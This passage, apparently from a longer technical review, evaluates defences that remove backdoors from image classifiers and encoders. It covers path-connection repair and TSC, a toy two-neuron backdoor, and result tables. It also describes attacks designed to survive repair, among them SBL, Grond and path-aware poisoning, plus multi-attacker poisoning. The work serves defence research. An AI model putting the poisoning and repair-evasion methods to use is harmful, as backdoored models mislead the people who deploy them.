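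The second curve is meant to recover clean accuracy. The network at its far end went through the damaging mixture in step 2, but realignment brings it closer to the suspect network, so a path between the two can keep the clean loss lower. Triggered loss rises along this curve from the suspect network towards the realigned one, and the defender stops partway.

This repair takes a fair amount of compute. Three rounds require training six curves for 200 epochs each. With 2,500 clean images, that is 3 million image presentations, compared with 5 million for training the original CIFAR-10 classifier.

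### A toy network with a two-neuron backdoor

The following toy example, which is not one of the experiments, illustrates how mixing a backdoored network with a rearranged copy of itself could remove the backdoor.

Let x_c be the ordinary content of an input and x_t the strength of the trigger, which is zero on all clean data. The suspect network is

f = relu(x_c) + 5 relu(x_t)

where relu returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One hidden neuron reads the content and has an output weight of 1. The other reads the trigger and has an output weight of 5. The correct answer is relu(x_c), so the network is perfect on clean data.

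Fine-tuning on clean data can't change the backdoor. The trigger neuron outputs zero on every clean input, so its weights get no gradient (taking the slope of relu at zero to be zero, as software normally does). The fine-tuned copy still has the 5. Every network on the path between the original and the copy has it too, because the control point starts at the average of the endpoints and its trigger neuron also gets no gradient.

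Now swap the two neurons in a copy and average it with the original. Each neuron in the average reads half of x_c and half of x_t, and each has an output weight of (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The two neurons are identical, so together they give

f = 2 × 3 relu(x_c/2 + x_t/2) = 3 relu(x_c + x_t)

On clean data, this answer is three times too large, so clean training now has an error to correct. The neurons that cause the error also carry the trigger. If training divides the output weights by three, the network becomes relu(x_c + x_t), and the trigger's weight has fallen from 5 to 1.

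That is the favourable outcome, but training could also correct the clean answers by shrinking the neurons' *input* weights on x_c from 1/2 to 1/6. The network would then be relu(x_c + 3x_t), with a trigger weight of 3. Plain gradient descent would do something close to this. The gradient for an input weight is proportional to the output weight, 3, while the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the input weight, 1/2. The input weights therefore start to change six times as fast, and with small steps the trigger weight ends at about 2.96. Both solutions are perfect on clean data, so the defender can't use the clean set to determine which one training has found.

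Zhao and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether path repair works by overwriting the backdoor with clean training or by mixing two networks that implement it differently. In TSC, both endpoints implement the backdoor with the same features in a different order. For one invisible trigger, SSBA, Peng and colleagues found that the loss rose much more along the curve to the reordered copy than along the path to a fine-tuned copy. This favours the idea that mixing breaks all kinds of features and clean training rebuilds only those needed for clean images. However, Peng and colleagues compared TSC only with a single ordinary path. A direct test would run ordinary path connection six times in a row to match TSC's amount of training.

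### Results on image classifiers

Peng and colleagues compared TSC with seven other repairs. The most informative comparisons are with FT-SAM and SAU, which both retrain the suspect network directly. FT-SAM is fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, where each step lowers the loss at a nearby point in weight space where the loss is especially high. It is meant to move backdoor-related weights further than plain fine-tuning does. SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) computes perturbations that fool the suspect network and trains the network not to respond to them.

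The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in per cent. ImageNet100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Data and attack (share poisoned) | Before repair | Path to fine-tuned copy | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet (5%) | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 7.6 | 92.2 / 3.5 | 89.3 / 1.7 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended (5%) | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 93.0 / 29.6 | 90.7 / 7.7 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
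| CIFAR-10, Blended (1%) | 93.8 / 94.9 | 93.6 / 93.1 | 93.0 / 49.4 | 90.0 / 36.2 | 91.1 / 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent (5%), clean-label | 93.3 / 98.3 | 92.9 / 99.9 | 92.6 / 57.2 | 91.5 / 1.5 | 90.0 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus (5%), clean-label | 93.7 / 90.9 | 93.6 / 86.6 | 93.2 / 27.9 | 90.7 / 1.6 | 91.4 / 14.5 |
| ImageNet100, BadNet (1%) | 84.6 / 99.9 | 85.1 / 99.9 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 72.8 / 0.3 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
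| ImageNet100, Blended (1%) | 84.9 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.6 | 83.9 / 82.0 | 69.2 / 0.5 | 75.9 / 6.4 |
| ImageNet100, SIG (1%), clean-label | 84.2 / 70.1 | 85.0 / 77.8 | 83.4 / 44.8 | 73.8 / 0.3 | 80.2 / 10.0 |

TSC removed most of the backdoor in every row, including the clean-label attacks, which path connection hardly affected or made slightly stronger. TSC also lowered clean accuracy. For Blended at 5% on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.66% to 90.14% as attack success fell to 10.53%. For Blended at 1% on ImageNet100, clean accuracy fell by 9 points.

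On CIFAR-10, TSC was not clearly better than SAU, the best alternative. SAU did better on both measures for Blended at 5% poisoning, and it left a lower attack success rate in most of the tests with at least 5% poisoning. TSC did better at 1% poisoning, where SAU failed to stop four attacks. TSC had a clearer advantage on ImageNet100, where its clean accuracy averaged 78.8% over 22 tests, compared with 74.3% for SAU. FT-SAM kept more clean accuracy than either but often left the backdoor in place.

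SAU also sometimes severely reduces the network's accuracy on clean data. For BadNet at 1%, clean accuracy fell to 65% on CIFAR-10 and to 10% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. TSC's clean accuracy on GTSRB never fell below 97%. A defender with a clean test set can at least detect this kind of failure in SAU.

Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful if the attack success rate ends below 15%. By this standard, TSC succeeded in every test on all three datasets, but the threshold makes it look somewhat better than it is. TSC's worst result was 14.48%, against Narcissus, and several others were between 10% and 13%. With a 10% threshold, TSC and SAU would each fail five of the CIFAR-10 tests. Even a 12% success rate may not be safe, because an attacker who can submit several triggered images needs only one to work.

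Peng and colleagues recommended t = 0.4 and three rounds after measuring how attack success, averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, varied with both settings. The results cover largely the same attacks, so the settings also call for some caution. A defender can copy them but can't check whether they suit an unknown trigger. The same settings also worked on ImageNet100 and GTSRB, and on two other types of network trained on CIFAR-10, which is somewhat reassuring.

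Peng and colleagues also ran TSC on networks without a backdoor, a control that few studies of repairs include, as *TARE* notes. Clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on ImageNet100 and 0.9 on GTSRB. The procedure itself may therefore account for more than half of the 3.5 points lost in the Blended test on CIFAR-10, but it would explain only about a third of the 9-point loss on ImageNet100. These comparisons are rough because the backdoored and clean networks came from different training runs.

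### Encoders trained without labels

Many repair methods need labelled images, but TSC needs only a training loss that the defender can compute on clean data. It can therefore also repair an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A backdoored encoder can pass its backdoor on to every classifier built on it.

Peng and colleagues tested encoders trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. The attack, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to give triggered images outputs similar to those for images of the target class. The defender repairs the encoder and then trains a simple classifier on its outputs. The tests used two rounds and t = 0.25.

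Across six combinations of encoder and task, TSC cut attack success from at least 98% to between 2% and 10%. Path connection to a fine-tuned copy worked better here than on ordinary classifiers, failing only on the two house-number tasks, where attack success was 66% and 34%. It beat TSC on both clean accuracy and attack success in two cases, both with an encoder trained on ImageNet. On STL10, a ten-class task, it gave 90.2% clean accuracy and 2.1% attack success, compared with 87.0% and 3.1% for TSC. On the GTSRB traffic signs, it gave 72.4% and 0.1%, compared with 69.5% and 6.5%. SSL-Cleanse, a repair designed for such encoders, removed the backdoors about as well as TSC. SAU and I-BAU, which use labelled data, did much worse when Peng and colleagues applied them to an encoder and classifier together. On one task, SAU reduced clean accuracy from 77% to 22%.

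The largest model repaired was the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The clean set contained about 120,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, many more than in the other tests. Path connection left attack success above 96% in all ten tests, while TSC reduced it to between 0.3% and 5.3%.

The repair's effect on accuracy varied widely across datasets. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", by comparing them with the class names, without training a classifier. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 94% to 90% on STL10 and from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10, but rose from 71% to 75% on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Peng and colleagues suggest that MS-COCO resembles Pascal VOC more than it resembles CIFAR-10, so training on it made the encoder lose features it needed for CIFAR-10. A defender who repairs a general-purpose model with one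 kind of clean data should therefore test it on the tasks it will be used for.

### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove TSC "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples". The theorem itself is weaker than that.

It compares two curves that start from the same network A, one ending at B and the other at C. For each layer, it measures how far apart the activations of two networks are on some dataset. The theorem assumes the following:

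- At every layer, C is at least as far from A as B is.
- B and C have weights of the same overall size in each layer.
- The bends of the two curves, c − m, also have the same size in each layer.
- The activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs.

All three networks must also fit the data well. Under these conditions, there are upper bounds U_AB and U_AC on the average loss along the two curves, with

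U_AB ≤ U_AC

For TSC, let C be the badly matched copy and B a better-matched one. The theorem then gives a higher upper bound on the loss along the curve to C than along the curve to B.

A higher upper bound on the loss doesn't imply a higher loss. The loss on triggered images could be close to zero on both curves, or even lower on the curve to C, without contradicting the theorem. Guaranteeing that the backdoor is gone would require a lower bound on that loss, which the proof doesn't provide. In the toy network, the trigger's weight can still be nearly 3 even though the copy is as badly matched as possible.

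The theorem also does not distinguish between triggered and clean images, so the ceiling rises for both, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why TSC needs its second curve. The repair requires triggered loss to rise while clean loss stays low. That difference has to come from training the curves on clean images alone. The theorem includes almost nothing about this training beyond the assumption that the bends turn out equally large.

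Another gap between the theorem and the procedure is that the defender chooses the reordering with the largest distance on clean images. Under the theorem, that choice supports a conclusion about triggered images only if the distances are ordered the same way on triggered images as on clean ones. This is plausible but not guaranteed, particularly when some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and barely activate on clean images.

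The theorem is better read as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee. The evidence that triggered loss rises comes from the experiments.

### Transformers and independent tests

Peng and colleagues repaired only convolutional image networks. Even their CLIP encoder was a 50-layer ResNet rather than a transformer. They report no tests on sound or language models, although they write in their plain-language summary that TSC works "regardless of the data type (images, sound, etc.)".

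Adapting the method to transformers would take some work. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers developed neuron alignment mainly on convolutional and simple feedforward networks and have only recently applied it to transformers, where vision models seem easier to align than language models. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), permutations are only a small part of the symmetries that matter. Some parts of a transformer allow more general transformations that mix units instead of only reordering them. Making a badly matched copy should still be easy, because some permutations are always available. Realigning the mixed network in step 4 could be harder, and clean accuracy depends on that step.

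Researchers have already tested other kinds of repair on transformers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested one on a transformer version of CLIP, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The better variant of the method reduced average attack success to 5.08%, by the paper's own measure, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.70 points.

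No one appears to have published an independent reproduction of TSC, although its code is public. *TARE* cites TSC but leaves it out of its main comparison of eight repairs. Reproduction matters because results for the same repair can differ a lot between studies. Peng and colleagues tested ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons, against Blended attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks still succeeded between 6% and 61% of the time, depending on the poisoning rate. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a 91% success rate for the same kind of attack after ANP.

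Results on small datasets are also a poor guide to results on harder ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then ran 16 defences on several datasets and network types, including the full ImageNet and a vision transformer, and found that good performance on the small datasets did not carry over to the realistic ones.

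## Attackers who prepare for the repair

In most of the tests so far, the attacker planted a backdoor without knowing how the defender would try to remove it. But an attacker who knows about path repair can train a model whose weights are designed to survive it. Zhao and colleagues and Peng and colleagues each designed such an attack against their own repair. The repair still worked in both cases, though the strength of this evidence depends on how good the attacks were.

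### What a convincing test requires

A successful adaptive attack shows a weakness in the defence, but a failed one could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is poor. The attack success rate alone doesn't show which, so a convincing test needs separate evidence that the attack was good.

It helps to test an adaptive attack at several strengths. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) proposes OrthoPurify, a repair for models that take both images and text. It removes directions in a weight update that differ from a benign reference by more than a set angle. The adaptive attacker adds a penalty, with strength λ, that pulls the backdoor's directions towards the reference. At λ = 0.28 and above, the backdoor failed even before repair, with attack success of at most 5.5%. Researchers who tried only those values would have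 credited the repair with stopping an attack that had already failed. At λ between 0.1 and 0.27, the backdoor worked and also survived the repair at its default angle of 50°, with attack success above 91%.

A stricter angle of 20° cut attack success to zero at every strength where the backdoor had worked, but a real defender could not have known to choose that angle. In a fair test, the defender chooses the settings before the attacker acts.

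The attacker should also train the backdoor to work after the repair. *GARD* (2026), which proposes another repair for image-text models, includes such an attacker. At regular intervals during training, the attacker applies a little of the repair to a copy of the model and adjusts the backdoor so that it still works on that copy. *GARD* reports that its repair withstood this attack.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a repair for language models that relies on a prototype, a reference pattern of how backdoors appear in the weights. The paper considers one attacker who knows only the method and another who has obtained the defender's prototype. In path repair, the closest equivalent to a secret prototype is the clean set. An attacker can look up everything else, including the recommended position on the path.

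Finally, an adaptive attack should do better against the repair than the ordinary attack it was built from. If it doesn't, testing with it adds little to testing with the ordinary attack. Either way, one failed attack is weak evidence that a repair can withstand adaptive attacks. *Lethe* (2025) reports one such failure, in which a merging repair cut an adapted attack's success rate from 99.70% to 8.59%.

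### A path with the backdoor all the way along

In Zhao and colleagues' test, the attacker trains two backdoored VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, then joins them with a curve trained on the same poisoned data. This training also changes the weights of the two networks, which are the curve's endpoints. Every network on the resulting curve has the backdoor, with attack success above 95%. The attacker releases only the two endpoints, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean images.

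The table shows the results for the defender's network at t = 0.27 and for fine-tuning.

| Clean images | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% | 3.8% | 88% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 2.9% | 84% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 83% | 3.6% | 82% | 4.4% |
| 250 | 81% | 4.2% | 80% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 75% | 5.6% | 69% | 5.9% |

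The path removed the backdoor even with 50 images, although the attacker had prepared for this repair. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data also removed it, which suggests that the attack was not very strong.

This is unsurprising because the attacker controls only two of the three sets of weights that define the curve. The defender discards the third, the attacker's control point, and trains a new one. The attack can work only if the defender's curve stays close to the attacker's, and nothing in the attacker's training encourages that. The attacker minimises the loss on poisoned data along one curve, without simulating how clean training would change it.

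The path-aware attack did shrink the safe stretch of the path to roughly t = 0.25 to t = 0.75. Under the ordinary attack, most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 were safe. The defender therefore has to move much further from the suspect endpoint, which makes up 56% of the mixture at t = 0.25, compared with 81% at t = 0.1.

A defender who reused t = 0.1, the position that worked against the ordinary attack on this architecture and dataset, might therefore have deployed a network that still had the backdoor.

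Whether their rule for choosing t by clean accuracy would have saved this defender depends on the number of clean images. If the released endpoints were about as accurate as an untampered VGG, at 88%, the defender would look for a network about 6 points lower, at 82%. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.27 still scored 90%, so the defender would choose a larger t, where the networks were safe. With 250 images, accuracy at t = 0.27 was already 81%, so the defender would choose a slightly smaller t, near the edge of the safe stretch. With 50 images it was 75%, and the defender would probably stop well short of the safe stretch.

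An attacker who supplies both endpoints could also make them nearly identical, leaving the defender with a very short path. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest using the one-model variant of the repair instead. In later tests by Peng and colleagues, that variant often left the backdoor in place.

The test used only one trigger, a white block, on one architecture and one dataset. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that writes errors directly into the weights. The attacker edited the endpoints and the control point so that at least three of the four errors worked everywhere on the attacker's curve. The defender's new path removed the errors almost completely.

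### A backdoored region around the model and its copy

Peng and colleagues' repair, TSC, starts from a single suspect model and connects it by a path to a copy whose neurons are badly matched to the model's. Their adaptive attacker tries to make the backdoor survive along that path. The attacker makes such a copy in advance and trains a curve between the model and the copy on a mixture of clean and poisoned images. Training also changes the models at both ends of the curve, as in the learned regions of Wortsman and colleagues. The attacker then releases one of these two models.

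They converted eight attacks in this way. Two of them, WaNet and Input-aware, are new here. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, and Input-aware's trigger differs from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 87% to 99% of triggered images before repair. The defender used TSC's standard settings and a clean set 5% the size of the training set. The table compares success rates (%) after TSC for the ordinary and adaptive versions of each attack. The attacker poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the ImageNet100 images.

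| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive | ImageNet100, ordinary | ImageNet100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1.90 | 2.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Blended | 10.53 | 7.26 | 6.35 | 9.61 |
| Input-aware | 5.07 | 4.85 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Label-consistent | 2.38 | 2.92 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| LF | 3.78 | 3.39 | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| SIG | 2.19 | 1.82 | 9.98 | 5.61 |
| SSBA | 2.18 | 2.68 | 4.91 | 7.67 |
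| WaNet | 1.34 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

TSC kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, and these attacks were no harder to remove than the ordinary ones. On average they succeeded slightly less often after repair, though the individual differences went in both directions, as they might between two training runs. The adaptive attack was also no harder to remove from encoders trained without labels, where its success rate after repair was between 1.9% and 6.1%, compared with between 1.7% and 10.3% for the ordinary attack.

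This looks to me less like a defence holding out against a strong attack than like an attack that missed.

Peng and colleagues' own explanation supports this. They plotted the loss on triggered images around the model and found that the attacker's curve ran through a region where the backdoor worked, while the defender's first curve passed through networks with much higher loss on those images. They attribute this mainly to the defender's training on clean images alone, since nothing in that training keeps the curve in the region that the attacker prepared. They add that many reorderings match about equally badly, so the defender's copy may be in a different place from the attacker's.

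The attack's design probably makes such a mismatch more likely. Both ends of the attacker's curve move during training, so the far end is no longer an exact reordering of the released model. The defender computes a new reordering of the released model, which need not match the attacker's endpoint. The attacker also prepares for only the first of the six curves that TSC trains, and by the second round the defender starts from a network the attacker has never seen.

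### Backdoors built to survive changes to the weights

Other attackers prepare for repair in general, not for path-based repair specifically. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls training and expects the defender to fine-tune the model. Its method, SBL, first trains the backdoor in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. It then simulates the defender's fine-tuning by continuing to train on clean images, with a constraint that helps preserve the backdoor.

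SBL comes closer to the standard set by *GARD* than either path-aware attack. With a small coloured square as the trigger on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 1.8%, and FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware form of fine-tuning, cut it to 2.5%. SBL's success rate was still 100% after either repair. Without the flat region, its success rate against FT-SAM fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the constraint.

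Pham and colleagues also tested networks along the straight line from the backdoored network to its fine-tuned copy. With SBL, attack success stayed high along the whole line. This is a problem for the one-model version of path connection, which uses those two networks as its endpoints.

Peng and colleagues tested both path repairs against SBL and against SAPA, a sharpness-aware data-poisoning attack. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

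| Data and attack (share poisoned) | Before repair | Path to fine-tuned copy | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SBL-BadNet (5%) | 90.79 / 93.48 | 92.26 / 91.82 | 91.02 / 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, SBL-BadNet (1%) | 91.71 / 88.64 | 93.23 / 86.11 | 91.54 / 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, SBL-Blended (5%) | 91.70 / 97.67 | 92.75 / 99.61 | 90.47 / 8.94 |
| CIFAR-10, SBL-Blended (1%) | 92.07 / 91.84 | 93.37 / 95.02 | 90.11 / 6.70 |
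| CIFAR-10, SAPA (5%) | 93.57 / 100 | 93.25 / 100 | 91.13 / 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10, SAPA (1%) | 94.01 / 99.97 | 93.83 / 100 | 90.37 / 7.41 |
| ImageNet100, SBL-BadNet (1%) | 72.64 / 100 | 82.24 / 90.44 | 77.48 / 0.22 |
| ImageNet100, SBL-Blended (1%) | 72.68 / 99.17 | 82.82 / 95.78 | 77.16 / 8.87 |
| ImageNet100, SAPA (1%) | 85.50 / 98.79 | 85.42 / 95.80 | 78.14 / 1.41 |

Path connection failed at every poisoning rate that Peng and colleagues tried on these two datasets. The lowest attack success rate it achieved was 71%, while the highest under TSC was 8.94%. A backdoor that can survive fine-tuning can evidently also survive a path to a fine-tuned copy, but TSC's reordered copy disrupts it about as much as it disrupts an ordinary backdoor.

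The ImageNet100 results for SBL could mislead a defender. The attack had lowered clean accuracy to about 73%, some 12 points below that of a normal network. Path connection raised it to 82%, but the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time.

The SBL backdoors used to test TSC may have been weaker than the originals. Pham and colleagues found that, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, SBL with the BadNets trigger still succeeded 100% of the time after FT-SAM. In Peng and colleagues' version of that test, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to 60%. An older repair, which prunes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes, reduced it to 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings weren't identical. SAU, the strongest alternative to TSC in the ordinary tests, also removed most of these backdoors, though SBL-Blended still succeeded 39% of the time on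 ImageNet100.

Grond is a newer attack that neither path paper tested. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences and found that every attack failed against at least one defence that works on the weights. It also found that the backdoors depended on a few unusually sensitive neurons, which pruning and fine-tuning could target. Grond suppresses such neurons while the attacker trains the model, which spreads the backdoor across more of the network.

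With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, Grond's attack success averaged 92% across four pruning repairs and 93% across five kinds of fine-tuning. For BadNets, the averages were 34% and 30%. FT-SAM reduced Grond's attack success the most, to 80%.

None of the 17 defences was a path repair, so we can only guess how well one would work. Spreading the backdoor across many neurons defeats repairs that depend on finding a few suspicious ones. TSC doesn't depend on finding any, so it might work just as well on a diffuse backdoor. But a trigger that relies on features the clean task also uses could survive the clean training.

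Grond's trigger may well be of that kind. It is a faint perturbation, computed to push a separately trained clean network towards the attacker's label. Such perturbations can fool networks that have no backdoor, so some of the attack success might remain even after a perfect repair. A test of TSC against Grond should therefore also measure the trigger's effect on an untampered network. It should give TSC and the other defences the same amount of clean data, because in Xu and colleagues' experiments most defences had clean sets only 1% the size of the training set, compared with 5% for TSC.

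### Attackers that the path tests left out

Neither path paper tests an attacker who simulates the repair during training and optimises the backdoor to survive it. Fully simulating TSC would take a lot of compute, because each simulation involves training six curves. But the attacker in *GARD* simulated only a small part of the repair at a time, and SBL resisted several kinds of fine-tuning after simulating a simple one, so an approximate simulation might also be enough for a backdoor to survive a path-based repair. Until someone tries this, the two path-aware tests mostly show that preparing a backdoored curve or region in advance doesn't work, because the defender's clean training leads to a different part of weight space.

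Both papers also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the clean set. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that repairs in general still rely heavily on adequate clean data. Training on contaminated data would favor paths that preserve the backdoor, because networks that respond to the trigger would have a lower loss on the triggered images. The clean set could be contaminated without any deliberate attack on the defender. If 1% of the training set's source is poisoned, someone who draws 2,500 "clean" images from the same source will get 25 triggered images on average. If the attack is clean-label, checking the labels won't reveal them.

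Zhao and colleagues tested path connection against their path-aware attacker with as few as 50 clean images. Less is known about how TSC handles a prepared attacker when clean data is scarce, because Peng and colleagues gave it a clean set of the usual size (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) in all of their adaptive tests. TSC also needs those images to choose its reorderings, so with only 50 it would have to estimate the correlations between hundreds of neurons from very few examples. An attacker who expected the defender to have so few images might have an easier time.

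Both path-aware attacks came from the researchers who had proposed the repairs. This is normal for a first paper, but people who have just built a defence have less reason to keep improving an attack that fails than people who are trying to break the defence.

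## Learned regions of weights and several attackers at once

Many training sets combine data from several contributors or from across the web, so one network may pick up backdoors from several independent attackers. Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, argued that backdoors planted at the same time tend to interfere with one another. In two further papers that year, they built a defence that samples networks from a region of weight space spanned by several trained networks, instead of from a path between two.

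### Do simultaneous backdoors interfere?

In Datta and Shadbolt's experiments, each attacker adds a private dataset to a shared one, and a single defender trains a network on all of it. Each attacker has its own target label and trigger, a pattern of random pixels. With one attacker, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 89.8%. With 100 attackers, it averaged 12.1%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, while accuracy on the defender's validation set hardly changed. Datta and Shadbolt call this the backfiring effect. They attribute it to the network's limited capacity, arguing that training keeps a backdoor only if it lowers the loss on the whole dataset, so most of the competing backdoors are not kept.

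Part of the drop has a simpler cause. The share of the joint dataset that one attacker poisons is

ρ = (1 − V) × p / N

where V is the defender's own share of the data, p is the fraction of each attacker's contribution that carries the trigger, and N is the number of attackers. With V = 0.1 and p = 0.4, a lone attacker poisons 36% of the dataset, and each of 100 attackers poisons 0.36%. Adding attackers therefore weakens each of them, even if their backdoors don't interfere at all.

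Dilution doesn't explain everything, though. In one test in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), ten attackers each replaced every pixel of every image they contributed with a fixed pattern. The network saw thousands of copies of just ten pictures, but attack success averaged only 10%. Even a small network should be able to memorise ten pictures, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely reason. The result would make sense if the triggers used in testing differed from those used in training. A lone attacker would not be hurt by this mismatch, because the network could learn to give all noise the same label. However, the paper describes each attacker's trigger as fixed, so this is only a guess.

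Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They put seven attacks into one CIFAR-10 training set, each with a different target label and each at the strength it would have had alone. Together the attacks poisoned about 8% of the images. The resulting 50-layer ResNet had 91.76% clean accuracy, compared with an average of 91.89% for networks with only one of the attacks. They did the same with six attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

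| Attack | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 | 35.0 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Blended random noise | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Blended dimple pattern | 99.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sinusoidal stripes (clean-label) | 18.9 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 49.4 |
| Narcissus | 75.6 | 99.9 | not tested | not tested |
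| Frequency pattern | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |

The backdoors weakened one another in some cases and strengthened one another in others. The single-pixel attack lost about half its success on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it went from useless to highly effective. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch attack, which uses the same corner of the image, made the network more sensitive to that corner.

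Seven attackers are far fewer than 100, and the seven used quite different kinds of triggers, whereas Datta and Shadbolt's attackers all used random pixels. Many similar triggers might still interfere with one another. But a defender can't count on interference, because a few ordinary attacks can coexist in one network with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Simultaneous attacks also weaken existing defences. Alex and colleagues tested six defences, most of which search the training data for poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, average attack success stayed between 46% and 83% with five of them, and the sixth discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to 10%. Their method, BaDLoss, tracks how the loss on each training image changes during training, discards the 40% of images that differ most from 250 known clean ones, and trains a new network on the rest. It cut average attack success to 8.0%,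 with 88.4% clean accuracy. None of these methods was a path repair, and the path repairs in the earlier experiments were tested against only one backdoor at a time.

### A region with one corner per dataset

Wortsman and colleagues trained a region of weights on a single dataset. Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces*, gave each corner a dataset of its own. All the networks start from the same random weights and train in parallel, and network i minimises

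L_i = (loss of θ_i on dataset i) + β × (average cosine distance from θ_i to the other networks)

Here θ_i is the network's weights, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls two sets of weights together. The cosine distance between two sets is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point the same way. Wortsman and colleagues used their penalty for the opposite purpose, to keep the corners apart. In the compressed region, the datasets already make the corners differ, and the penalty is meant to keep them close enough for mixtures to work.

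A sampled network is

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N, with each α between 0 and 1

Unlike the coefficients in a simplex, these don't have to add up to one. With three corners, setting them all to 1 gives weights three times the average of the corners' weights, and setting them all to 0 gives a network whose weights are all zero. The scale may matter less than it seems, because in a simple ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged.

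Datta and Shadbolt used the region in three main ways. They deployed its centre, which is the plain average of the corners. They averaged the predictions of 1,000 randomly sampled networks. They also tested the sampled networks on labelled data and kept the best one. A defender could do the first two, but would need correctly labelled triggered images to find the best network for triggered images.

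Their main test split CIFAR-10 into three subsets with a different backdoor trigger in each and trained a three-layer network on each subset. The centre correctly classified 55.3% of clean images and 55.3% of triggered ones. CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes pieces of training images into one another, scored 55.6% on clean images and 49.0% on triggered ones. The results don't include an attack success rate. The centre's accuracy on triggered images implies that it gave the attacker's label to at most about 45% of them, which is a weak bound.

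The clean accuracy is also far below the 85% to 94% of most CIFAR-10 networks in the path experiments. Datta and Shadbolt stopped training early, when the loss reached 1.0, to save computing time. A method whose accuracy on triggered images matches its clean accuracy when clean accuracy is 55% may not do so when clean accuracy is 90%.

The region did poorly on some changes it hadn't been trained on. Its centre scored 23.9% on images redrawn in the style of paintings, against 49.0% for CutMix, and 28.2% on rotated images, against 51.4%. Another region, trained on rotated images, shows a problem with sampling. Its best sampled network scored 59.6% on clean images, but a defender without labels could use only the centre, which scored 19.0%, or the average of 1,000 networks, which scored 19.2%.

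### Three defences for pooled data

The *Low-Loss Subspace Compression* paper adapts this region to the case of several attackers. The defender knows which contributor supplied which data, and can choose among three defences:

- Agent indexing trains one network per contributor, on everyone else's data. When an input arrives, the defender uses the network that never saw data from whoever sent it.
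- Agent augmentation adds triggers from 200 simulated attackers to part of the defender's own data, in the hope that so many backdoors will spoil the real ones.
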